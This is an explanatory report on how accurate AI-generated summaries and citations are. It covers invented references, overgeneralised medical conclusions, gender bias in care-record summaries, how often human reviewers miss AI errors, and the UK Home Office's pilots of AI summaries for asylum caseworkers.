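Naser recounts that in 2023 researchers found GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. These figures still circulate but are out of date. The difference between GPT-4's 18% and the 35.3% for 2026 models doesn't show that models have got worse, because the tasks and definitions differed. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that some studies count a reference as either real or fake, while others score it field by field.

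Invented references now appear in the literature that reviewers search. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one in 277 from early 2026. Fabricated references have also appeared in official documents.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

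A link checker can find an address that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether a real page supports the sentence that cites it. This second kind of error matters more now that most products search the web. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered orthopaedic exam questions at least as well as senior trainees but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, including some it gave for correct answers.

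For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, 62 of them from US drug labels. In one case they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Someone else had taken the job five months earlier, but Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them, and answered yes, citing PayPal's website.

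Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and relied instead on snippets, the few lines of text a search engine shows under each result. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same frozen search results, answers based on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

Giving a model the correct page doesn't always prevent errors, because what it learned in training can override what is on the page. One small model, Qwen3-8B, still affirmed an outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases when the correct page was in its prompt. In some failures, the new answer ranked higher partway through the model's processing, but the old one ranked higher by the end. Officials would be most exposed to this error when something has changed recently, such as a drug's safety warning or the government of a country that an applicant has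 fled.

Only 2.6% of Luna's answers in ordinary use cited a page that contradicted them. In the controlled test, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 9.4% across models. The true rate of bad citations is probably higher, because Walters and colleagues counted a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicted the answer, not if it was merely irrelevant. Most of their prompts also required a fixed form of answer, and in a separate check that requirement made Luna 17.5 points less likely to endorse a false claim.

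### Conclusions broader than the study allows

A trial reports what happened to patients in a specific group, on specific doses, over a specific period. A summary that drops those limits presents the result as generally true. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts and 600 on 100 full medical articles. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantity or the group studied ("patients benefit"), changed the result from past to present tense, or turned a description into advice.

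One of the original studies reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor who read only that description would not know the trial lasted 26 weeks.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the machine summaries as in the abstracts. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds across all models roughly doubled again, though the effect was not uniform. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves.

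| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee compared machine summaries of the full articles with summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The machine summaries, from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 30 of 100 human summaries were too broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 of 100 machine summaries were. The human summaries were also written by specialists for specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralized more.

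Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That recommendation needs some care, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions per 100 medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet only ChatGPT's result was statistically significant. Their findings on the present tense need care too. One summary changed "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats, and many doctors would think nothing of it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted, so their rates mix harmless changes of style with dangerous ones.

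### Lost caveats, and whether newer models do better

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of this test on 2026 models. The closest study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines a related error, the loss of uncertainty. Models rewrote scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version was more or less certain than the original. One report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and the rewritten version gave it as the cause.

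When the models rewrote findings as news, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 of 55.7%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash of 69.5%. Gemini made half of all the findings more certain and Claude about a third, but GPT-5.4 made only 15.1% more certain and weakened about twice as many. By the same measure, human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of such findings, although they were not following the same instructions. The same three models changed the certainty of between 18.6% and 27.4% of the radiology sentences, which are closer to what a case file contains, mostly by increasing it.

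Belem and colleagues also tested smaller models on whole documents. These models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims in academic abstracts, but only 2–5% of those in radiology reports. In the abstracts, they made claims more certain at least three times as often as less certain. These results are less reliable than the others because the researchers had not properly checked the automated judge they used for whole documents against people. Even on single sentences, human annotators agreed only weakly about which version was more certain.

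So overgeneralisation may well have shrunk in some models since 2025, but nobody has measured by how much, and a closely related error is still common. Newer findings also conflict with some of the 2025 advice. Peters and Chin-Yee suggested setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. This cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in their data, but in Belem and colleagues' data it made distorted certainty more common in every model tested. Asking for care, however, no longer backfired. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty reduced distortion in news rewriting from 64.3% to 41.9%.

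It is unclear why models strengthen claims when they summarize. Belem and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful link. Models may instead have picked up the confident style of science journalism, or post-training may have favored decisive answers because people prefer them.

Repeated paraphrasing can add to the distortion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% came out more certain after one pass and 40% after five. Text is paraphrased many times in workflows where agents hand it to one another, as in the system Cruz and colleagues built.

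Dropping a single "may" from an evidence review can remove the reviewers' judgement of how certain a finding is. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5's response to a question about shoulder surgery in muscular dystrophy noted the absence of randomised trials but still concluded that the surgery works. The correct answer was "no evidence". The model also sometimes confused "no evidence" with "no effect". That distinction matters to a funder, who might pay for a trial of a treatment with no evidence but would have good reason to refuse if trials had already shown the treatment to be useless.

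### Different output from the same input

A model picks each word partly by chance unless its temperature is set to zero, so two runs on the same file can produce different summaries. Many chat products don't let users change this setting. *Not too long do read* (2025) found extreme variation in the length of models' very short summaries of scientific papers. Naser ran each prompt three times. Of the references that appeared in at least two runs, 88.9% were real, which suggests that many of the invented references differed from run to run.

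A model's tendencies vary less from one run to the next than its wording does. Peters and Chin-Yee had ChatGPT-4 summarise the same articles on three occasions, and the rate of broad conclusions did not differ significantly between occasions. An office can therefore learn from a test how often a model overgeneralises, but not whether a particular summary does. Because the wording varies, two claimants with identical files could get different summaries. If the office doesn't save the summary its official read, it may be unable to reproduce it for an appeal.

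### Emphasis and omission

Omissions are hard to count because every summary leaves out most of its source, and someone has to decide which facts mattered before calling a gap an error. In data extraction, a form lists those facts in advance, so Gartlehner and colleagues could find that missed items were the most common error, but case files come with no such form.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. If a health problem appeared only in the man's summary, the model had treated the same fact differently, and nobody had to judge how important it was.

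Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between summaries for men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more about mental health. These average differences are modest, but some individual pairs differ sharply. In one pair, the man was described as going into hospital with a fall and being treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman with the same record was described as having a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man living alone was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while his female counterpart was described as independent "despite her limitations".

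The hospital summary leaves out the diagnoses. The summary of the 84-year-old woman also changes the emphasis, because "despite" presents her condition as something she has overcome. Gemma used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 for men, and "complex" 105 times for women and 167 for men. Councils allocate care by need, so a care manager who read these summaries might well visit the man first, though Rickman did not test this.

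The models hardly made anything up. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a term that was not in the record. A check for invented diagnoses would have passed nearly all of Gemma's summaries.

Both models were small and date from 2024. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation. It has since reached its fourth, and Rickman's results don't cover either generation. The comparison also can't detect a fact that a model drops from both versions, so Llama 3 could have treated men and women equally and still left out a great deal about both.

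### Two true summaries

Suppose that a council has to decide whether to pay for a carer to look in on an elderly woman at night. The file contains this note, which is invented:

> Mrs Hale, 81, lives alone. On most days she washes, dresses and cooks without help, and she walks to the shop with a stick. She has fallen twice since June, both times at night on the way to the bathroom. The second time she lay on the floor until a neighbour came at eight. Her daughter visits on Sundays. Mrs Hale says she is coping. Her doctor has stopped the tablets that made her dizzy.

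An official who read only this summary would refuse Mrs Hale a carer: "Mrs Hale, 81, washes, dresses and cooks without help on most days and walks to the shop with a stick. Her daughter visits on Sundays. Her doctor has stopped the tablets that made her dizzy, and she says that she is coping."

Another reads: "Mrs Hale, 81, lives alone and walks with a stick. Her daughter visits on Sundays. She has fallen twice since June, both times at night, and after the second fall she lay on the floor until a neighbour came in the morning." An official who read only this would approve the carer.

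Every statement in both summaries is true, and each could link to the correct source sentence. Both mention the Sunday visits, which sound like support in the refusal and like isolation in the approval. The selection of sentences, whether by a person or a machine, had largely determined the decision before the official began.

Someone who reads the whole note will probably wonder whether the tablets caused the falls. If they did, and the doctor stopped them after the second fall, Mrs Hale may now be safe at night. If she fell after stopping them, she probably isn't. Each summary mentions only one of the two, the tablets in the one that supports refusal and the falls in the one that supports approval, so neither official would think to ring the doctor.

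This is why omission is the hardest of these errors to detect. If a summary falsely stated that Mrs Hale had never fallen, a checker could compare that claim with her note and find the error. If the summary simply leaves out a fall, the checker has no claim to look up. The quality of the writing gives no warning either, since even machine learning experts could not reliably tell machine-written abstracts from human ones in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). As with a result missing from an extraction form, the only sure way to find the gap is to read the source. For Mrs Hale's note, that takes half a minute. For a 300-page file summarised in 12 statements, checking the statements means looking up 12 passages, but checking for omissions means reading all 300 pages.

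## Do human reviewers notice when a summary is wrong?

Reviewers catch some errors but miss many, and they probably miss a larger share as the tool gets better. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have planted mistakes in AI advice and recorded how doctors responded. There is much less evidence on people who screen studies or check summaries of case files.

### Why people stop checking

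Research on whether people notice automated errors began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran flight simulations with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes raised a false alarm or failed to report a problem. Many participants acted on false alarms that their other instruments contradicted. People with the aid also overlooked problems that people without it spotted on the gauges.

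Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later studies and saw a large overlap between automation bias and complacency, the habit of not watching an automated system closely enough. Both come from how people divide their attention, and both affected experts as well as novices. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 more recent studies with 19,774 participants. The results were less uniform, with over-reliance varying according to people's expertise, their knowledge of AI and the effort that checking required. Explanations of the AI's reasoning might make users more willing to accept a system, but they often did not make decisions more accurate.

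The simplest reason officials defer to a summary is that it saves effort. An official can agree with a summary in a minute but may need a day to check it against the file. People defer more when output is harder to verify, which is a problem here because offices most want summaries of the files that nobody has time to read.

People also tend to adjust too little from the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If a model rates the evidence on the invented relapse drug as high-certainty, a rater who would have written "low" on a blank form may settle on "moderate" and feel she has corrected the software firmly. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, suspects a similar effect even when software only points to the key passages in a paper, because the researcher may then prioritize those passages.

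Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. A caseworker who has opened forty source links and found the right passage behind every one can reasonably open somewhat fewer tomorrow, since she has other work to do. But she judges the tool by the errors she has noticed, which leaves out the ones she missed. Over-reliance also came up when the UK Home Office interviewed people about its AI case summaries.

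People are more likely to miss software's errors when they have too much to do, because they shift their attention to the tasks that no software is doing for them. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research that found the same problem in people with only one task, if that task was demanding enough, so relieving an official of other work would not necessarily solve it.

Responsibility can also be shared among so many people that nobody checks the summary. The official assumes that the developers tested the tool, the manager assumes that the official read the file, and both assume that a dip sample (a small selection of outputs checked after the event) would reveal any serious problem. Making one person clearly responsible may not solve this. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decision. One possible reason is that a mistake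 is easier to defend when the person followed the recommended answer.

### Forty-four doctors and three planted errors

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who should have been hard to fool, because they had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

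Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o or use ordinary reference sources instead. Half of them received the recommendations as the model had written them. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, in random order. The registry text on MedPath, a clinical trials site, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians then scored every answer, without knowing which group it came from, on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

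The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

If those averages cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the physicians lost about 28 points on the three cases with errors. The loss was probably larger among those who read the advice. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group did so. If the whole loss fell on that 70%, it would average about 40 points each.

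The trial shows that participants still made many mistakes after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The sample was also small, at 44 people, and the trial used written cases rather than real patients.

### Is it automation, or just bad advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. Doctors who receive a plausible but mistaken opinion will do worse whoever wrote it, so the result may be weak evidence about automation.

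They have a point about the design, because both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether that advice was correct. To isolate the effect of automation, a trial would need another group of doctors who received the same errors in the same words but believed that a senior colleague had written them. If those doctors did as badly as the ones who thought the errors came from ChatGPT, then believing the advice came from a machine would have had no additional effect. If they did better, the difference would measure automation bias in the narrow sense.

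A group with no advice would also be useful, because the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from good advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 73%, the errors only cancelled the benefit of consulting ChatGPT. If they would have scored 85%, the unaltered advice added nothing and the errors caused the whole gap.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI advice. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only from 10% or less). Wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no advice.

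In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank the possible diagnoses in a case before and after they had access to a chatbot, which had not been altered to mislead them. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot's influence on them as high, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but couldn't tell whether the change was right.

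Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with human advice in two experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either experiment.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu may well be right that people defer to a plausible answer from almost any source. That should worry an institution as much as excessive trust in machines would, because a false summary does the same damage whichever reason led an official to approve it. The remedy, however, depends on the reason. A course on how language models fail might help if people trust machines too much, but it would address the wrong cause if they seldom recheck anything that reads well. In that case,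 the office should also worry about its analysts' memos.

How often reviewers notice errors also affects the comparison between machine-written and human-written summaries. If officials miss the same share of errors in both, the office should use whichever kind has fewer errors to begin with.

### Experience helps, but not enough

Experts resist bad advice to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

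| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped most when the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists then did more than 25 points better than the beginners, compared with less than 3 points better when the suggestions were correct. Even so, they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

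The experiment used a fictitious AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a real product with that error rate would soon lose its users. The artificial setup could bias the result either way. The frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious than a good tool would, but they also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers and may have taken less care than usual.

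All of these participants could see all the evidence at once because a mammogram or a written case fits on a screen, but someone checking a summary of a 300-page file can't. The experiments also mainly tested commission errors. Detection rates for omissions in long files are probably lower than any measured so far, though that is a guess based on how the tasks differ.

### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

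Reviewing a summary is a different job from taking advice on a diagnosis. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to summary review. The study used 100 admissions to the New York hospital system NYU Langone, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's own clinicians and one generated by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

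Ten resident physicians edited both versions. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record, then three minutes to make each version complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented facts. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. Neither group was told who had written each version.

The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' drafts. The edits altered the meaning of the AI drafts about half as much (2.4% against 4.9%), as measured with a separate language model. The senior physicians gave 200 comparative ratings, two for each pair, and found the edited AI versions more complete. On invented or mistaken content, they saw no difference in 129 ratings, favoured the clinicians' version in 52 (only slightly in 43 of them) and favoured the AI version in 19. Many of the AI errors involved awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

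The AI drafts got less editing and kept more errors. Deference to AI can't fully explain this, because the residents didn't know which drafts came from a machine, although they may have guessed from the style. Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, nevertheless presents the study as a case of residents trusting the machine too much. Another possible explanation is that a fluent and complete text gives an editor fewer reasons to stop and look something up.

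No one counted the errors in the drafts before the residents edited them. If the AI drafts began with 100 errors and the clinicians' drafts with 50, and the residents removed 40% from each, 60 errors would remain in the AI drafts and 30 in the others, even though the residents were equally careful with both. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible causes, along with the model's training data, the prompt, how the tool processed the notes, and the study design.

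The average AI draft had 282 words, which take more than a minute to read, so the residents had less than two minutes left to find and fix mistakes. In a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025), *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the residents had never met these patients and may have missed subtle errors for that reason. A doctor who had treated a patient would remember whether the fever came before the operation. An official who decides a case from a file, without having met the person, has the same disadvantage as the residents.

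The tool is out of date. GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text, so the tool summarised notes and then summarised the summaries, which often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need that workaround. NYU Langone has also had the developer add links from each fact to the clinical note behind it, and it plans a randomised trial of how the tool affects the quality of notes and the time doctors spend on them.

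Results from real wards and clinics look better. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week Stanford pilot in which 11 hospital physicians used summaries from a workflow built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pilot found low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings. However, the harm figures relied on the physicians' own reports, so they would leave out any errors the physicians didn't notice.

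*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial included no deliberately planted errors, so it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

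### Advice that fits what the reader already thinks

Deference to advice also depends on its content. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background as well as the source of the prediction. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this pattern selective adherence.

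In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. The officers might well have overruled the system if it had made a mistake that clashed with their experience.

The same habit means that a correct recommendation may not change the mind of an officer who is wrong, and that a reviewer is least likely to catch the errors she would have made herself. A care manager who already expects old women to cope would see nothing odd in the summary from Rickman's study that called an 84-year-old woman independent "despite her limitations". Human review adds most when the reviewer and the tool have different blind spots, but a model trained on human writing may share quite a few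 of the reviewer's.

### Reviewers who work with AI suggestions

Very few experiments have tested people screening or appraising studies with AI suggestions. The most relevant is *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a set of preregistered experiments with 977 participants in three groups: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. Participants decided whether abstracts belonged in a review. Some saw an AI recommendation to include the abstract, some saw an AI disapproval, and some saw no AI input. The abstracts also appeared with the name of a prestigious journal, the name of a less prestigious journal or no journal name.

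The AI's appraisal strongly and consistently influenced participants in all three groups. The journal's name had little effect, except that participants were more likely to include an irrelevant abstract if it came from a prestigious journal. Because one group had no AI input, this study avoids part of the objection to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. It didn't include the same appraisals from a human colleague, so it can't show that the AI had more authority than a person would have had.

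The result matters for any review that counts a person and a model as two screeners. Otto-SR, the Toronto workflow, missed about 7 of every 200 eligible studies. Suppose a person screens the same records without seeing its answers and finds 82% of the eligible ones, as the human screeners in that study did. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's and the team keeps every record that either of them keeps, she will catch 5 or 6 of the 7, and the review will lose 1 or 2. If she sees the software's "exclude" decisions first and, as a result, misses half of the studies she would have caught, the review will lose about 4, but the published report would mention two screeners in both cases.

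In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task close to what reviewers do with a machine-made table. They gave 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked them to accept or flag values that an AI had extracted. Participants accepted more wrong values when they also had to supply the correct value for anything they flagged. That fits the explanation that people miss errors because they are saving effort, since the requirement made flagging an error more work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

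*A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* mentions a concern that when software ranks records by likely relevance, the ranking could influence which ones people include. A screener who knows she has reached the bottom of the list may expect to reject everything there.

Some teams let people decide first and then have a language model check their decisions. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), language models flagged human screening mistakes that could otherwise have left some evidence out of the review. Deciding first keeps screeners from anchoring on the model's answer, though they may be reluctant to change their own. The researchers recommend this approach but say its effect still needs a quantitative study.

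Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a review system that stops at mandatory checkpoints so that a researcher can inspect the output. The checkpoints guarantee only that somebody clicked a button before the work continued, not that they inspected anything. After using the system briefly, 22 of 63 users (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. With so few users, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 47%, and people don't always do what they say in a survey.

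Macnamara proposes an experiment that would fill much of the gap in the evidence. Skilled researchers would be randomly assigned to extract data for a review with AI as an assistant, as an independent second coder, as a judge, or without AI. She guesses that they will defer more to a "judge" than to an "assistant" because the title implies authority. Until someone runs the experiment, the best evidence about trained reviewers is indirect. In the extraction study by Gartlehner and colleagues, people who verified Claude's work were about as accurate as people who did all the work themselves. Any deference therefore didn't make them much less accurate overall, but we can't tell from the study how many of Claude's errors they let through.

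### What happens when the tool improves

Romeo and Conti write that people trust a more accurate system more and often stop evaluating it critically. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool produces N summaries, a share e of them contain an error, and reviewers catch a share d of those, then N × e × (1 − d) wrong summaries get through, so a drop in d can offset a drop in e.

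The table applies this to 1,000 summaries. The detection rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the sum works.

| Summaries with an error | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong summaries | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 70% | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| 3% | 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 3% | 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

If an office replaces a tool that has a 9% error rate with one that has a 3% rate, and its reviewers remain as vigilant, the errors they miss fall by two thirds, from 27 to 9. If the reviewers relax and catch only 30% of errors, they miss 21, a drop of less than a quarter. The 3% tool still leaves fewer errors than the 9% tool did as long as reviewers catch more than 10% of them. But a smaller improvement in the tool can leave more errors than before. If the new tool errs 5% of the time and reviewers catch 30% of its errors, they miss 35, which is 8 more than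 with the 9% tool in the table.

Nobody seems to have measured how fast detection falls as language models improve, so the real figures could be much better or much worse than these. There is also reason to expect a fall among reviewers who stay just as alert. As models improve, crude errors such as an invented trial or a wrong age will probably disappear first, leaving a larger share of omissions and shifts of emphasis, which are harder to see.

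Reviewers cannot easily notice this change. With the first tool, they find an error in 63 of 1,000 summaries, or 6.3%. With the tool that errs 3% of the time, at 30% detection, they find one in 9 of 1,000, or 0.9%. The tool seems to them to have become seven times better, but it has become only three times better. That impression encourages them to check even less, so they find fewer errors and the tool looks better still.

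Managers who count corrections will make the same mistake. Small and colleagues took lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better, and the higher ratings for completeness partly support that. But editors may also change less because they are tired. An office can tell which explanation is right only if it knows how many errors the drafts contained, either because it planted them or because somebody reread a sample of files in full.

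Reviewers also spend more time on each error they catch. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 checks take about 167 hours. That is 2.6 hours per error if reviewers catch 63 errors, and more than 18 if they catch 9. A manager who sees only the second figure may decide to stop the checks, although preventing 9 wrong decisions about asylum or home care could easily justify 167 hours of work.

Detection rates can change. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, accuracy warnings raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 points. But an office that has measured 70% detection with one tool would have to measure again for the next tool and after each upgrade. In every row of the table, a person checks every summary, yet 9 errors get through in one row and 35 in another.

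## What happened when the UK Home Office gave asylum caseworkers AI summaries?

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether people who ask for asylum have a well-founded fear of persecution. The caseworker has to weigh what the applicant said at interview and information about the country the applicant fled. Since April 2026, caseworkers have had an AI tool for each kind of evidence.

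### One tool for the interview, one for the country

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools that the department piloted. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the caseworker. Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that finds and summarises passages from the department's country policy notes and its answers to earlier queries about conditions abroad.

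The Home Office has not publicly named the model it uses. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, identifies it in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. OpenAI's current models are several generations ahead, so an upgrade might well remove some of the errors described below. In an earlier briefing, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026), the organisation objected that the search tool summarises country notes that are already summaries.

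Alex Norris, the minister responsible until July 2026, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. The Home Office says the same of the search tool, whose users still need to open the full country note. This is formally correct, because only the caseworker has the authority to grant or refuse a claim. But a summary can still influence the decision, as the two summaries of Mrs Hale's falls would have done. In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove objected that a human in the loop may still decide on the basis of an inaccurate summary.

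### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. The summarisation pilot had two phases of eight weeks.

| | Case Summarisation | Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
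| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved was a 32% reduction, so caseworkers must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. The search tool saved 25 of its 37 minutes at the decision-writing stage and the rest before the interview. The two savings add up to an hour per case, but nobody measured the combined saving because the pilots ran in different units.

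Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Of the users, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. Ministers and critics both quote that percentage, but it appears to represent 6 of the 26 people who answered a survey after the first phase. With so few replies, the true share could be from about 11% to 42%, and that range assumes the 34 people who didn't reply felt much the same as those who did.

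The survey also found that 42% thought the summary gave the right amount of information. Context reported this as less than half saying the summary gave them the correct information, which is a different and more damaging claim.

The summaries had no links to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved little time as a result.

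The Home Office also concluded that the tool had no effect on the quality of decisions. Staff assessed a dip sample of decisions from both groups and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. A similar share passed in each group, and the assessors attributed none of the failures to the tool.

This result is weak evidence that the tool is harmless. The evaluation doesn't give the size of the dip sample, but the comparison group logged only 95 cases. Even if the assessors had checked every logged case and passed about 60% of them, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The tool could have made one decision in ten worse, and the effect might well not have shown up in the comparison.

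The assessments may not have been reliable. John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) that senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' quality assessments. Only 38% of these checks on decisions had a satisfactory result in the 12 months to October 2025. The figure was even lower in the previous 12 months, which included both phases of the summarisation pilot. Careless marking tends to make a real difference between two groups harder to detect.

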